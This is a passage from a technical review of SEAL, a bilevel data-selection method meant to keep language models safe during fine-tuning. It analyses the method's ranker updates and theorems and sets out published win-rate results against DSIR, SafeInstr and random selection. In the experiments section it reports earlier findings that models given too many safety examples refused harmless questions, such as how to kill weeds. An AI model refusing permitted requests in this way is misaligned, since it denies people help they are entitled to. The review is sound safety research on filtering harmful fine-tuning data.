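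*Efficient Penalty-Based Bilevel Methods* (2025) gives weak penalties some theoretical support, finding that the penalty strength need not be extremely large if the outer loss is nearly flat around the inner solution. In the safety problem, however, if the safe loss were nearly flat, small changes to the fine-tuned model would hardly affect it, so changing the data weights would do little to reduce that loss.

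### When the models have not finished training

The comparison between the two models also depends on how far each has trained. Both start from the same parameters, so every gap is zero at first, and SEAL takes only one gradient step on each model per ranker update. In the published updates, only the main model's step on a candidate is multiplied by $\gamma$. With plain gradient descent and $\gamma=0.09$, the auxiliary model therefore learns the candidates about 11 times faster.

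In the original toy case, suppose both models start at $a=1$, $b=0$ and take ten steps of size 0.1 using all the data, with equal shares. The gaps are +0.17 for the helpful example, +1.09 for the harmful one and +3.69 for the hard one. The hard example doesn't conflict with anything in the safe set. Its gap is large because the auxiliary model has begun to learn it and the main model hardly has. It therefore loses weight, while the harmful example gains weight because its gap is below the average of 1.65.

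Multiplying the auxiliary model's step by $\gamma$ would fix this. Then $b$ would stay the same in both models, and the hard example's gap would stay at zero. The Adam optimizer, which Shen and colleagues used, should also reduce the imbalance, because it rescales each parameter's steps separately. The danger is greatest when the customer's task is unlike the safe set, since the main model must then learn the task from the candidates alone.

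### BOME and ScaleBiO

SEAL belongs to a family of penalty methods that differ mainly in how they set the strength and train the auxiliary model. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *BOME! Bilevel Optimization Made Easy*, use the same loss difference but calculate a new strength at every step:

$$\rho=\max\left(\eta-\frac{\langle\nabla L_{\text{safe}},\nabla P\rangle}{\|\nabla P\|^2},\,0\right),$$

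where both gradients cover the model and the weights together, and $\eta$ is 0.5 by default. If the two gradients are at right angles, the strength is 0.5. It rises when lowering the safe loss would increase the penalty, and it falls, possibly to zero, when one step can lower both. BOME also has no long-running auxiliary model. At each update it copies the current main model and trains the copy on the inner loss, for ten steps by default. Differences left over from earlier training therefore cannot build up between the two models, although ten steps may leave the copy far from the inner solution.

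ScaleBiO, the method that learns one weight per data source, uses nearly the same three updates as SEAL. Pan and colleagues set a large penalty strength in advance and apply it to the candidate step of both models, so both models learn the candidates at the same rate when their step sizes are equal. To save memory, they update only a randomly chosen block of each model's parameters at a time. Their convergence proof assumes a strongly convex inner loss, which a language model does not have. Still, ScaleBiO is closer than SEAL to meeting the conditions under which the loss gap approximates the hypergradient.

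### From ranker to fine-tuned model

The three updates produce a ranking, and SEAL uses it in a pipeline with four steps:

1. **Obtain a safety-trained model.** A provider will usually have one already. For Pythia-2.8B, which had only been pretrained, Shen and colleagues did the safety training themselves, with supervised examples followed by DPO.
2. **Train the ranker.** The main and auxiliary models both start from a safety-trained model, which may be smaller than the one the provider wants to fine-tune.
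3. **Select the data.** The provider keeps a chosen fraction from the top of the ranking.
4. **Fine-tune the safety-trained model.** This is ordinary, unweighted training on the selected examples.

The final training run takes only the selected examples from the ranker's training. It uses neither the safe set nor the penalty, so any improvement in safety has to come from SEAL's removal of the other examples.

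## What does the memory-saving version compute?

SEAL's full algorithm uses an auxiliary model to distinguish candidates that conflict with the safe set from candidates that are merely hard to learn. Shen and colleagues leave this model out of their experiments to save computation, so their published results come from a memory-saving version. The ranker update in that version differs from the loss gap that approximates the hypergradient. S-BDS makes the same simplification.

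### The update that remains

The memory-saving version assumes that a single model $\theta^\dagger$ could fit every candidate almost perfectly:

$$\ell(\theta^\dagger;c_j)\approx 0\quad\text{for every } j.$$

If so, the lowest possible weighted candidate loss is about zero for any choice of weights. Its derivative with respect to the weights is then about zero too, and the auxiliary model's loss drops out of the ranker's update. Shen and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable when the trainable parameters far outnumber the examples, as they do when training adjusts the whole model. The main model still trains on both data sets as before, but the ranker's update becomes

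$$\omega\leftarrow\omega-\alpha\,\ell(\theta;c_j)\,\nabla\sigma_j(\omega).$$

The loss is never negative, so drawing an example always lowers its own parameter, and the softmax raises all the others slightly. What matters for the ranking is the balance of these movements. Write $\ell_k$ for the main model's loss on example $k$ and $p_k$ for the example's softmax share. By the softmax derivative, the average change in $\omega_k$ over a uniformly drawn example is

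$$-\frac{\alpha}{N}\,p_k\,(\ell_k-\bar\ell),\qquad \bar\ell=\sum_{j=1}^{N}p_j\ell_j.$$

An example therefore loses weight if its loss is above the weighted average and gains weight if its loss is below, and the update uses no other information about the example.

The assumption is also stricter than the formula requires. If the auxiliary model had a loss of 1.2 on every candidate, subtracting 1.2 from each $\ell_k$ would also lower $\bar\ell$ by 1.2, and the average update would stay the same. The simplification causes problems when some candidates are intrinsically harder to predict than others. A multiple-choice answer and a rambling conversation differ in difficulty whether or not either is harmful.

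### Whose loss is it?

The loss comes from the main model, which trains mostly on the safe set. If each scheduled increase in $\gamma$ took effect at the end of an epoch, $\gamma$ was 0, 0.03 and 0.06 over the three epochs for Llama 3, so even in the last epoch the safe examples had a coefficient of 0.94 and the candidates 0.06. For Merlinite, Shen and colleagues trained the ranker with a smaller model, Phi-3-mini, for two epochs. Under the same assumption, $\gamma$ was 0 in the first and 0.02 in the second.

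The imbalance may be much larger, because the main model's update also multiplies the candidate gradient by the example's weight. Shen and colleagues say they used the plain softmax, which makes the initial weights about 0.000009. If their code follows the printed formulas, the candidate gradient's coefficient starts at about 0.0000005 or less. The main model would then be almost exactly a safety-trained model fine-tuned on the safe set, and the ranker would demote examples to which that model assigned low probability.

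This is deduced from the published updates and assumes plain gradient descent. Under Adam, which Shen and colleagues used, the weight of an example with a loss of 2 need not fall twice as fast as that of an example with a loss of 1, so the final ranking of examples may only roughly follow their losses.

In S-BDS, Shi and colleagues keep the near-zero-loss assumption but multiply the loss term by $\gamma$, whereas SEAL's ranker updates at full strength even when $\gamma$ is 0. With the entropy term and a fixed main model, the best weights in S-BDS would be proportional to $e^{-\gamma\ell_k/\lambda}$, so candidates with lower loss would always get higher weights. With $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=0.06$, a candidate with a loss of 3 would have 89% of the weight of one with a loss of 1. The measured weights are much less even, with the top 1% on the Orca mixture averaging 3.6 times the uniform weight.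 Unless S-BDS used a far larger $\gamma$, its ranker had not converged to this solution, and part of the ranking probably reflects the order in which training drew the examples and how the optimizer scaled its steps.

### A hard example and a harmful one

The two-parameter toy case shows what can go wrong, because its hard but harmless example depends only on $b$ and has no effect on safety. The table gives the main model's losses under three training conditions.

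| Main model | Helpful | Harmful | Hard but harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma=0.5$, fully trained | 0.58 | 1.78 | 2.00 |
| $\gamma=0.06$, fully trained | 0.50 | 2.42 | 2.00 |
| $\gamma=0.06$, ten steps of size 0.1 from $a=1$, $b=0$ | 0.39 | 2.34 | 7.54 |
| Exact derivative of the safe loss, for comparison | −1.5 | +1.5 | 0 |

With $\gamma=0.5$ and equal shares, one update over all three examples changes their parameters by $+0.29\alpha$, $-0.11\alpha$ and $-0.18\alpha$. The hard example's parameter falls the most, although the full algorithm would have raised it slightly.

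A weak penalty helps if training runs to completion. With $\gamma=0.06$, the main model stays close to the safe value $a=1$, where the harmful example has the highest loss, so its weight falls furthest. The hard example still loses weight, for reasons unrelated to safety.

After only ten steps, the result is much worse, as it is with the full algorithm. The main model has barely begun to learn $b$, and the hard example's high loss raises the average loss to 3.42. The harmful example's loss is below that average, so it gains weight.

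In a real fine-tuning job, $b$ could stand for knowledge the customer has and the model lacks, such as the names of a company's products. Answers that use this knowledge have high losses because the model has yet to learn it. When the safe set covers different subjects, the memory-saving ranker will tend to demote the examples that would help the customer most.

A provider could avoid much of this without keeping two models in memory. It could first train an auxiliary model on the equally weighted candidates, record the model's loss on each one, and delete the model. The ranker would then subtract each candidate's recorded loss from the main model's loss on it. In the toy case the recorded losses are 1, 1 and 2, and subtracting them restores the gaps that the full algorithm uses when the weights are equal. The recorded losses would become less accurate as the weights changed, and the provider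 would need an extra training run. Shen and colleagues do not report a comparison with this approach, or one between the memory-saving version and their full algorithm.

### Do the published rankings follow loss?

Most of the six top-ranked answers that Shen and colleagues print look easy to predict, because they reuse the prompt's wording or follow a fixed form. One labels a tweet's sentiment with the stock phrase "The correct answer is", another chooses between two names given in the question, and a third quotes back the sentence it judges. These answers are also harmless. A long, playful answer that compares gamma decay to an atom burping looks harder to predict.

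The bottom of the ranking is also partly consistent with sorting by loss. When a user asks for a profane statement, one low-ranked reply is just "did you mean profane?", which is harmless but unexpected. The harmless sentence about an association's headquarters in Brussels is harder to explain, because it mostly repeats words from its prompt. It does leave out an apostrophe, and an unlikely token raises the average loss more in a short reply. A token with a probability of 0.001 adds 0.69 to the average loss of a ten-token reply, compared with 0.07 for a reply of 100 tokens. A dozen examples without their losses are not enough to tell how closely the ranking follows loss.

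Ranking by loss can still remove harmful data. After a dangerous request, a safety-trained model gives high probability to a refusal, so the first tokens of a reply that complies have low probability and therefore high loss. The ranker can then draw on the model's original safety training, even if the safe set contains no refusals. This may explain some of SEAL's success.

However, the signal is weak for long replies. If the first three tokens of a 200-token answer each have a probability of 0.01, together they add only 0.07 to its average loss, and the remaining tokens may be as predictable as those of any other fluent explanation.

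The source of the data matters here too. SEAL's main model trains on SlimOrca, so it should find other SlimOrca answers easier to predict than red-teaming dialogues. Xiao and Chen (2025), in *A Unified Understanding of Offline Data Selection and Online Self-refining Generation*, an earlier version of the paper by Xiao and colleagues, analyse a related method in which the weights depend explicitly on the losses:

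$$\lambda_k=\frac{e^{-\tau\ell_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{-\tau\ell_j}}.$$

Here $\tau$ is a positive constant that controls how sharply the weights fall as the loss rises. With $\tau=1$, the toy losses of 0.58, 1.78 and 2.00 give weights of 0.65, 0.20 and 0.16. The paper's explanation is that a candidate whose loss stays low while the model also trains on the trusted data probably comes from the same distribution as that data. If so, a low loss indicates that the candidate resembles the trusted data, not that it is safe.

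A small experiment could show how much the ranker adds to a simple loss score. Researchers could fine-tune the safety-trained model on the safe set, measure each candidate's loss once, and discard the 20% with the highest losses. They could also score and filter the candidates with the original safety-trained model, which needs no further training. If these selections largely matched SEAL's and produced equally safe models, the learned weights would be unnecessary.

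### Perfect fit makes positive weights irrelevant

The near-zero-loss assumption also causes a difficulty for the two-level problem itself. If one model can fit every candidate perfectly, the lowest weighted loss is zero, and a model reaches it only by having zero loss on every example with positive weight. The softmax gives every example a positive weight as long as its parameters are finite, so the inner solutions are the models that fit the whole candidate set, including the harmful examples, whether an example's weight is 0.5 or 0.001.

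Suppose the candidate set contains a harmful example with loss $(a+1)^2/2$ and a task example with loss $(b-1)^2/2$, and the safe loss is again $(a-1)^2/2$. If both weights are positive, the inner loop ends at $a=-1$, $b=1$, where the safe loss is 2. If the harmful example's weight is exactly zero, the inner loop no longer determines $a$, so the outer level can choose $a=1$ and reduce the safe loss to 0. The best achievable safe loss therefore has zero derivative at all positive weights and drops from 2 to 0 only when the harmful example's weight reaches zero.

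The ranker can still move in the right direction. With a finite penalty, the main model compromises between the safe and harmful examples instead of fitting the harmful one perfectly. At equal shares and $\gamma=0.06$, a fully trained main model has a loss of 1.88 on the harmful example and zero on the task example, so the harmful example's weight falls. Both auxiliary losses really are zero here, so the memory-saving version makes the same update as the full algorithm with a fully trained auxiliary model. The weight approaches zero but never reaches it, and SEAL then removes the example by discarding the bottom of the ranking.

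Xiao and colleagues deal with the difficulty by allowing parameters of minus infinity, which give a weight of exactly zero. The possible inner solutions then include every model that fits at least one candidate perfectly, and the two-level problem becomes a search for the lowest safe loss among those models. This makes the theory consistent, but a parameter can't reach minus infinity in a finite number of ordinary gradient steps.

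### What the theorems guarantee

Their Proposition 1 is the result that the best weights fall entirely on useful examples, those that a model with the lowest possible safe loss can also fit perfectly. It assumes that at least one candidate is useful and that some model fits the entire candidate set. The proof is short:

1. Putting all the weight on one useful example allows a model with the lowest possible safe loss, so every best solution must reach that loss.
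2. The weighted candidate loss at the solution is zero, so every example with positive weight has zero loss.
3. The solution therefore fits each of those examples perfectly and has the lowest safe loss, which makes each of them useful by definition.

The proposition allows some useful examples to receive no weight. As the first step shows, a best solution can put all the weight on a single useful example. The other 111,999 candidates would then tie at zero, and the selection among them in an 80% cut would be arbitrary. The theory therefore supports leaving out conflicting examples but gives no reason to expect a meaningful order among those that don't conflict.

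Theorem 1 compares the two-level problem with direct mixing, which minimizes $m$ times the average candidate loss plus $1-m$ times the safe loss. It keeps the assumptions of the proposition and adds that no model minimizes both losses at once. Let $A$ be the lowest candidate loss among models with the best possible safe loss. Let $B$ be the smallest increase in safe loss, above its minimum, among models that fit all the candidates. Direct mixing ends with a strictly higher safe loss whenever

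$$m>\frac{B}{A+B}.$$

To see why, suppose direct mixing reached the minimum safe loss, $v$. Its objective would be at least $mA+(1-m)v$. A model that fits all the candidates can achieve $(1-m)(v+B)$, which is lower when $mA>(1-m)B$, so the first solution would not minimize the objective. If $A$ is 0.3 and $B$ is 0.1, the result applies when the candidates have more than a quarter of the total weight.

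The earlier version by Xiao and Chen stated the advantage for every positive $m$. The revised theorem does not cover mixtures below the threshold, so a provider that adds enough safe data might do just as well with direct mixing.

The comparison also somewhat favors the two-level problem, which can reach the lowest possible safe loss once a useful example exists, so direct mixing can at best tie. The theorem doesn't compare how well the two models learn the customer's task, and the two-level solution may fit only one candidate. The theorem also describes a model that the outer level selects for its low safe loss, but SEAL discards that model after the ranking.

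### The convergence theorem

Theorem 2 is the convergence result for a one-layer transformer trained without an auxiliary model. Besides the large vocabulary and perfect fit, it assumes that every step updates on all the data and that the internal representations of the tokens are linearly independent at some starting step. The penalty strength is $\epsilon^{-1/2}$, where $\epsilon$ is the target value of the penalised objective. The number of steps needed grows only with the logarithm of the starting loss divided by $\epsilon$. The theorem also sets a minimum for $\epsilon$, so it does not guarantee convergence to zero.

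A further condition limits how high the loss can be at the starting step:

$$\frac{8V l\,e^{\sqrt2\,BR}}{s^2}\le\max_{0\le S\le S_H}S\,e^{-2B^2S}.$$

Here $V$ is the vocabulary size, $l$ is the rescaled penalised loss, $B$ bounds the size of the inputs, and $R$ is the size of the output matrix. $S_H$ limits how far training may move, and $s$ measures how independent the representations are.

As printed, this condition appears impossible to satisfy. The right-hand side is at most $1/(2eB^2)$. If the two data sets contain $n$ response tokens in total, $s^2$ is at most $B^2/n$, because the representations have limited total size. A model whose output matrix has size $R$ cannot be arbitrarily confident, so $l$ is at least $e^{-\sqrt2BR}\log V$. Substituting these bounds gives

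$$8\,n\,V\log V\le\frac1{2e}\approx0.18,$$

which is false even for one token and a vocabulary of two. A different argument might repair the proof, but the theorem as it stands does not guarantee convergence for any model, and so it cannot support the memory-saving version.

### How limited training brings the weights back

In practice, fine-tuning stops long before a perfect fit, so the weights can affect the result. In the toy case with one harmful and one task example, suppose the inner loop starts at the safe value $a=1$ and takes ten steps of size 0.1. The safe loss rises to 0.32 if the harmful example has a weight of 0.5, but only to 0.005 if the weight is 0.05. After 10,000 steps, the loss is 2 in both cases.

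Jonathon Byrd and Zachary Lipton found the same pattern in deep networks in *What Is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2019). Example weights had a clear effect early in training, but the effect faded over later epochs, and penalising large parameters restored some of it. Xiao and Chen also cite theoretical work by Runtian Zhai and colleagues (2023) on why reweighting may not improve on ordinary training.

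When many models solve the inner problem equally well, the algorithm's starting point affects which one it finds. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol et al., 2022) shows that results can depend heavily on whether the inner model restarts after each outer update or continues from its previous state. SEAL's main model continues from its previous state, so its losses, and therefore the ranking, depend on the whole history of training.

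LoRA can also preserve the effect of the weights by limiting what the model can fit. When a model can't fit every example, the weights influence which ones it fits better. Shen and colleagues justify the near-zero-loss assumption with the case in which all parameters are trainable, but for Llama 3 they trained only about 62 parameters per candidate. The loss was also far from zero in a test by Xiao and Chen on SEAL's candidate mixture. It was still 1.25 after offline selection, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.29 per token.

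These limits make the weights matter, but they also weaken the argument for dropping the auxiliary model. An auxiliary model with the same LoRA parameters and the same short training would also have substantial losses, which would probably differ between candidates. In the memory-saving version, those differences count against the harder examples.

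## What did the original SEAL experiments show?

Shen and colleagues compared the memory-saving version of SEAL with simpler methods on three safety-trained models. In the main test, they fine-tuned each model on RedOrca, a mixture of 90,000 SlimOrca examples and 22,000 red-teaming dialogues. The safe set also came from SlimOrca, and SEAL kept the top 80% of the candidates. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are useful for comparing methods but not for judging the safety of current models.

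### What the win rate measures

After fine-tuning, each model answered a set of test prompts. GPT-4 compared each answer with one from a reference model, which had trained on all of RedOrca in the ordinary way, and chose the better of the two. The win rate is the percentage of prompts on which GPT-4 chose the tested model's answer, so 50 means parity with ordinary fine-tuning. There were three test sets:

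- **Anthropic HH** contains held-out dialogues from the "helpful and harmless" collection. Its score mixes helpfulness with safety.
- **SlimOrca** contains held-out instructions of the kind that make up most of the candidate set. It measures performance on the task.
- **HEx-PHI** is the set of 330 harmful instructions by Qi and colleagues, with 30 in each of 11 categories that Meta's or OpenAI's usage policies prohibit.

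A win rate does not reveal how often a model gives harmful answers. Suppose GPT-4 always prefers a harmless answer to a harmful one and otherwise splits its choices evenly. If the reference model answers harmfully on $h_{\text{ref}}$% of prompts and the tested model on $h$%, then

$$\text{win rate}=50+\frac{h_{\text{ref}}-h}{2}.$$

A score of 69 would then mean 38 percentage points fewer harmful answers. But a model could also score 69 without giving fewer harmful answers, if its refusals were more polished than the reference model's. Qi and colleagues used absolute harm grades, which would have avoided this ambiguity, but Shen and colleagues do not report such grades.

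The judging procedure has known biases. It follows *AlpacaEval*, a tool by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) for comparing answers to ordinary instructions. When one answer was noticeably longer, their GPT-4 judge chose it 68% of the time, and human judges chose it 64% of the time. In a later version of the tool, asking the reference model for as much detail as possible raised its win rate from 50% to 64%, and asking it to be concise lowered the rate to 23%. According to its documentation, the tool does not measure the harm a model could do. Shen and colleagues describe a plain win percentage and mention no correction for length.

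One published example shows why length matters. When asked for help hacking into a company's database, the SEAL-trained Llama 3 refused in 116 words and suggested reporting security flaws responsibly. The model trained on DSIR's selection refused in eight words. Both answers are safe, but a judge biased toward detail would probably rate the first higher. This bias doesn't decide every comparison, though. On the same prompt, GPT-4 rated a nine-word refusal above a longer one that went on to recommend online hacking tutorials.

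Li and colleagues also found that automatic judges tend to favour answers like their own, although this bias was weaker than length bias. GPT-4 also wrote SlimOrca's answers, so dropping the red-teaming dialogues could increase the model's wins by moving its style closer to GPT-4's, in addition to any improvement in safety.

### The competing methods

Random selection keeps a random 80% of the candidates. It is an important control for the amount of training. All the methods train for the same number of epochs, so keeping 80% of the data means 20% fewer training steps. Less fine-tuning may do less damage to a model's safety, whichever examples remain.

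DSIR comes from Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, who designed it to find pretraining text that resembles a target collection. It lists the words and pairs of adjacent words in each example and sorts them into 10,000 buckets. It then estimates how often each bucket occurs in the target text ($\hat p_b$) and in the text to be filtered ($\hat q_b$). If bucket $b$ occurs $z_b$ times in an example, the example's score is

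$$\log w=\sum_b z_b\log\frac{\hat p_b}{\hat q_b}.$$

A phrase that is twice as common in the target as in the raw data adds 0.69 to $\log w$. DSIR samples examples without replacement, with probabilities proportional to $w$. The SEAL experiments used the safe set as the target, so DSIR and SEAL had the same trusted data.

The score is a sum, so it depends on length. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports that DSIR favours short documents because the terms are negative on average over the text being filtered. RedOrca is unusual because most of its candidates come from the same collection as the target. For those candidates, the terms should be positive on average, so longer SlimOrca examples would score higher. The bias towards short documents therefore may not explain the eight-word refusal.

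SafeInstr adds safety examples to the fine-tuning data without removing any of it. It is based on *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-3.5 to write safe responses, most of them refusals, to 2,000 questions from Anthropic's red-teaming data. Adding a few hundred of these examples to 20,000 general instructions made models substantially safer with little loss of ability. Shen and colleagues added them to RedOrca at the recommended 2 to 3%. This is direct mixing on a small scale, with refusals in place of SEAL's safe set. The refusals are well targeted because they answer questions from the same source as RedOrca's unsafe dialogues.

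### Llama 3 and Merlinite

The first table gives the win rates for Llama 3 8B Instruct, with the three tests weighted equally in the average.

| Method | Anthropic HH | SlimOrca | HEx-PHI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Random selection | 50.78 | 50.80 | 56.31 | 52.63 |
| DSIR | 57.57 | 55.84 | 53.95 | 55.79 |
| SafeInstr | 57.97 | 54.22 | 64.49 | 58.89 |
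| SEAL | 60.22 | 53.88 | 69.29 | 61.13 |
| SEAL with SafeInstr | 67.19 | 53.91 | 77.28 | 66.13 |

For Merlinite-7B, the results were as follows.

| Method | Anthropic HH | SlimOrca | HEx-PHI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Random selection | 60.00 | 55.00 | 49.97 | 54.99 |
| DSIR | 62.34 | 52.97 | 56.37 | 57.23 |
| SafeInstr | 64.38 | 53.59 | 62.85 | 60.27 |
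| SEAL | 76.72 | 55.78 | 61.50 | 64.67 |
| SEAL with SafeInstr | 76.41 | 53.75 | 64.87 | 65.01 |

The paper's headline gains over random selection, 8.5 points for Llama 3 and 9.7 for Merlinite, are differences between these averages. Most of each gain comes from the two tests that involve safety, HH and HEx-PHI. With Llama 3, SEAL beat random selection by 9.4 points on HH, 3.1 on SlimOrca and 13.0 on HEx-PHI. With Merlinite, the margins were 16.7, 0.8 and 11.5. Leaving out SlimOrca, the task test, would raise the average gains to 11.2 and 14.1. Merlinite's largest gain is on HH, however, where GPT-4's judgments may have reflected helpfulness as well as safety.

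Other methods beat SEAL on some tests. With Llama 3, DSIR scored highest on SlimOrca, and SafeInstr scored slightly higher than SEAL. With Merlinite, SafeInstr beat SEAL on HEx-PHI. Shen and colleagues also divided Llama 3's HEx-PHI results into 11 categories. SEAL without added safety examples ranked first in six of them and second in three.

With Llama 3, DSIR scores lower on HEx-PHI than random selection. This is puzzling, because red-teaming dialogues and SlimOrca differ so much in vocabulary that DSIR should have discarded most of the dialogues. Either it did not discard most of them, or discarding them does little to improve this score, in which case SEAL's advantage must have another cause. Shen and colleagues do not report how many of the dialogues each method kept.

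Adding the safety examples to SEAL's selection raised Llama 3's score by 8.0 points on HEx-PHI and 7.0 on HH, with almost no change on SlimOrca. The two methods probably complement each other because SEAL removes examples that would counteract the refusals. Merlinite gained only 3.4 points on HEx-PHI and lost 2.0 on SlimOrca.

A model can also improve its HEx-PHI score by refusing too much. Bianchi and colleagues found that too many safety examples made models reject harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill weeds. The SEAL experiments do not specifically test for this, although a model that routinely refused ordinary requests would do poorly on SlimOrca.

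### How much could be chance?

Shen and colleagues report one score per method, without repeated runs or error bars. Some of the uncertainty comes from the limited number of prompts, and this part can be roughly estimated. With 330 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.8 points. Most of the published HH and SlimOrca scores match a whole number of wins out of 640, which suggests 640 prompts per test and a standard error of about 2.0 points. The difference between two methods has a standard error of about 3.9 points with 330 prompts and 2.8 points with 640 if the results are independent, and less if the methods tend to win on the same prompts.

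By this measure, SEAL's four safety gains over random selection are unlikely to come from the choice of prompts, since each is at least about three standard errors. With Llama 3, its lead over SafeInstr is much less certain, at 2.3 points on HH and 4.8 on HEx-PHI. With Merlinite, SEAL clearly leads SafeInstr on HH, by 12.3 points, and SafeInstr's 1.4-point lead on HEx-PHI is negligible.

This calculation leaves out the variation from training the same method again with a different random seed. The random-selection results suggest that this variation could be substantial. With Merlinite, dropping a random fifth of the data raised the HH score by 10 points and left HEx-PHI unchanged. With Llama 3, it raised HEx-PHI by 6.3 points and hardly affected HH. If less training simply preserved more safety, the two models should have shown a more similar pattern. When Xie and colleagues tested DSIR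 on text classification, they averaged five seeds and reported standard deviations, which ranged from 0.1 to 4.5 points across eight data sets. Those tasks are quite different from SEAL's, but reporting averages and standard deviations over several seeds would have made SEAL's results easier to interpret.

### A smaller model

Pythia-2.8B is the smallest of the three models and the only one for which Shen and colleagues trained all the parameters.

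| Method | Anthropic HH | SlimOrca | HEx-PHI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Random selection | 54.22 | 41.25 | 55.51 | 50.33 |
| DSIR | 50.62 | 44.36 | 50.38 | 48.45 |
| SafeInstr | 47.03 | 44.51 | 52.75 | 48.10 |
| SEAL | 62.19 | 49.53 | 54.51 | 55.41 |

SEAL has the highest average, 5.1 points above random selection, but its only clear lead in safety is on HH. Random selection beats SEAL by one point on HEx-PHI, or about three prompts. On SlimOrca, SEAL comes close to ordinary fine-tuning, while the other methods fall well below it.

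Shen and colleagues suggest that the other methods' task scores fell because removing good examples hurts a weaker starting model more. That could explain the low scores of random selection and DSIR, but SafeInstr removes nothing and still lost 5.5 points. The few refusals it adds may have hurt this model's performance unusually strongly, or scores may vary a lot between training runs. Shen and colleagues also attribute SEAL's smaller gains on Pythia to a less capable model producing a worse ranker. The comparison can't isolate that cause, because Pythia also had different safety training and all its parameters were trained.

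### Harmless candidates

Another experiment left out the deliberately unsafe data. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 49,900 examples from OpenOrca, the larger collection that SlimOrca comes from. The safe set was 49,900 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca. The selection methods kept 90% of the candidates.

| Method | Anthropic HH | SlimOrca | HEx-PHI | Average change from 50 |
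|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | 52.03 | 49.84 | 52.58 | +1.48 |
| DSIR | 48.59 | 49.53 | 51.38 | −0.17 |
| Random selection | 50.16 | 48.75 | 53.48 | +0.80 |

SEAL's average gain was 1.48 points, only 0.68 more than random selection's. Random selection scored higher on HEx-PHI, 53.48 to 52.58. None of these differences is large enough to rule out chance. Shen and colleagues left out SafeInstr because they saw no advantage from it here.

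Using Alpaca as the safe set may have limited what SEAL could achieve. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Alpaca made GPT-3.5 Turbo less safe, so there is little reason to expect a ranker that favours candidates compatible with Alpaca to favour those that preserve refusals. SEAL gained little with this safe set, but the experiment does not show how it would perform on harmless customer data with a safe set of actual refusals.

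Another group found that safety examples can help when the task data are harmless. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that attack success fell to nearly zero on two sets of harmful requests after the same Llama 2 model was fine-tuned on school maths and 2,483 harmful requests with safe responses. Unlike a win rate, attack success directly measures how much harmful behaviour remained, but the task and tests differ too much for a direct comparison with SEAL.

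### Keeping the safe set for the final training

SEAL normally leaves the safe set out of the final fine-tuning, but a provider that owns 112,000 trusted examples could train on them as well. The published 2025 version of the paper tests this with Pythia-1B. The reference model is trained on the safe set mixed with all the candidates, and it is compared with training on the safe set plus only SEAL's selection and with training on the safe set alone.

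| Harmful share of candidates | Method | Anthropic HH | SlimOrca | HEx-PHI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Safe set only | 49.69 | 47.81 | 50.90 | 49.47 |
| 0% | Safe set and SEAL's selection | 51.25 | 49.69 | 50.63 | 50.52 |
| 10% | Safe set only | 50.50 | 49.37 | 56.06 | 51.98 |
| 10% | Safe set and SEAL's selection | 53.12 | 52.20 | 55.76 | 53.69 |
| 50% | Safe set only | 60.31 | 52.50 | 61.25 | 58.02 |
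| 50% | Safe set and SEAL's selection | 62.50 | 55.93 | 58.50 | 58.98 |

SEAL's average advantage over direct mixing grows from 0.5 points with no harmful candidates to 3.7 with 10% and 9.0 with 50%. This supports selection when much of a customer's data is harmful. But training on the safe set alone gives most of the same benefit, and it matches or beats SEAL on HEx-PHI in all three cases. Since this training doesn't use the candidates, its scores rise mainly because the directly mixed model gets worse as the harmful share grows.

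On SlimOrca, SEAL scores 1.9 to 3.4 points higher than training on the safe set alone. The customer's harmless examples account for this gain, which is small partly because the safe set already teaches the same task. If a customer's task were unlike the safe set, the examples SEAL selected would add more, but selecting them would be harder.

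## Does the advantage hold in later and independent tests?

Other researchers have since run SEAL on new data and new models, nearly always as a baseline for their own method. It has mostly beaten random selection by a point or two, or not at all. Most of the evidence comes from three studies. Shi and colleagues tested SEAL on medical answers. Xiao and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with SEAL's, tested a closely related method on SEAL's data mixture. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment*, compared SEAL with Safety Optimal Transport (SOT) on four models and five kinds of task.

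| | Medical test | SEAL's own mixture | SOT's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning examples | 25,000 | 56,000 | 5,000 |
| Share that is risky | 20% | About 20% | 10% |
| Safe set | 25,000 medical answers checked by clinicians | General instructions, or preference pairs | 50 examples of the customer's task |
| Measure of safety | Share of answers that a judge rated safe | Loss | Share of answers that a judge rated harmful |
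| Training runs per result | 1 | 4 | Not reported |

### Medical answers

Shi and colleagues gave five selection methods the same 25,000 candidates, 5,000 of them high-risk originals. Each method kept 20,000, while standard fine-tuning used all 25,000. To measure safety, they asked each fine-tuned model 466 patients' questions, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 (declines and redirects to safe help) to 5 (gives clearly dangerous advice). The safe rate is the share graded 1 or 2. The health score measures medical ability on 5,000 conversations, using criteria that physicians wrote for each one.

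| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, safe rate | Llama 3.1 8B, health score | Qwen3 8B, safe rate | Qwen3 8B, health score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 57.30 | 15.10 | 79.83 | 30.78 |
| Random selection | 62.88 | 14.58 | 81.76 | 31.23 |
| DSIR | 62.66 | 16.99 | 81.33 | 32.42 |
| LESS | 63.09 | 16.45 | 81.97 | 31.34 |
| SEAL | 64.67 | 18.85 | 82.62 | 31.32 |
| S-BDS | 69.31 | 19.04 | 85.62 | 31.78 |

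SEAL came second on safety with both models, but it beat random selection by only 1.8 points on Llama 3.1 and 0.9 on Qwen3, or about eight and four answers out of 466. Random selection, which drops a random fifth of the data, raised Llama 3.1's safe rate by 5.6 points over standard fine-tuning, nearly half of S-BDS's gain.

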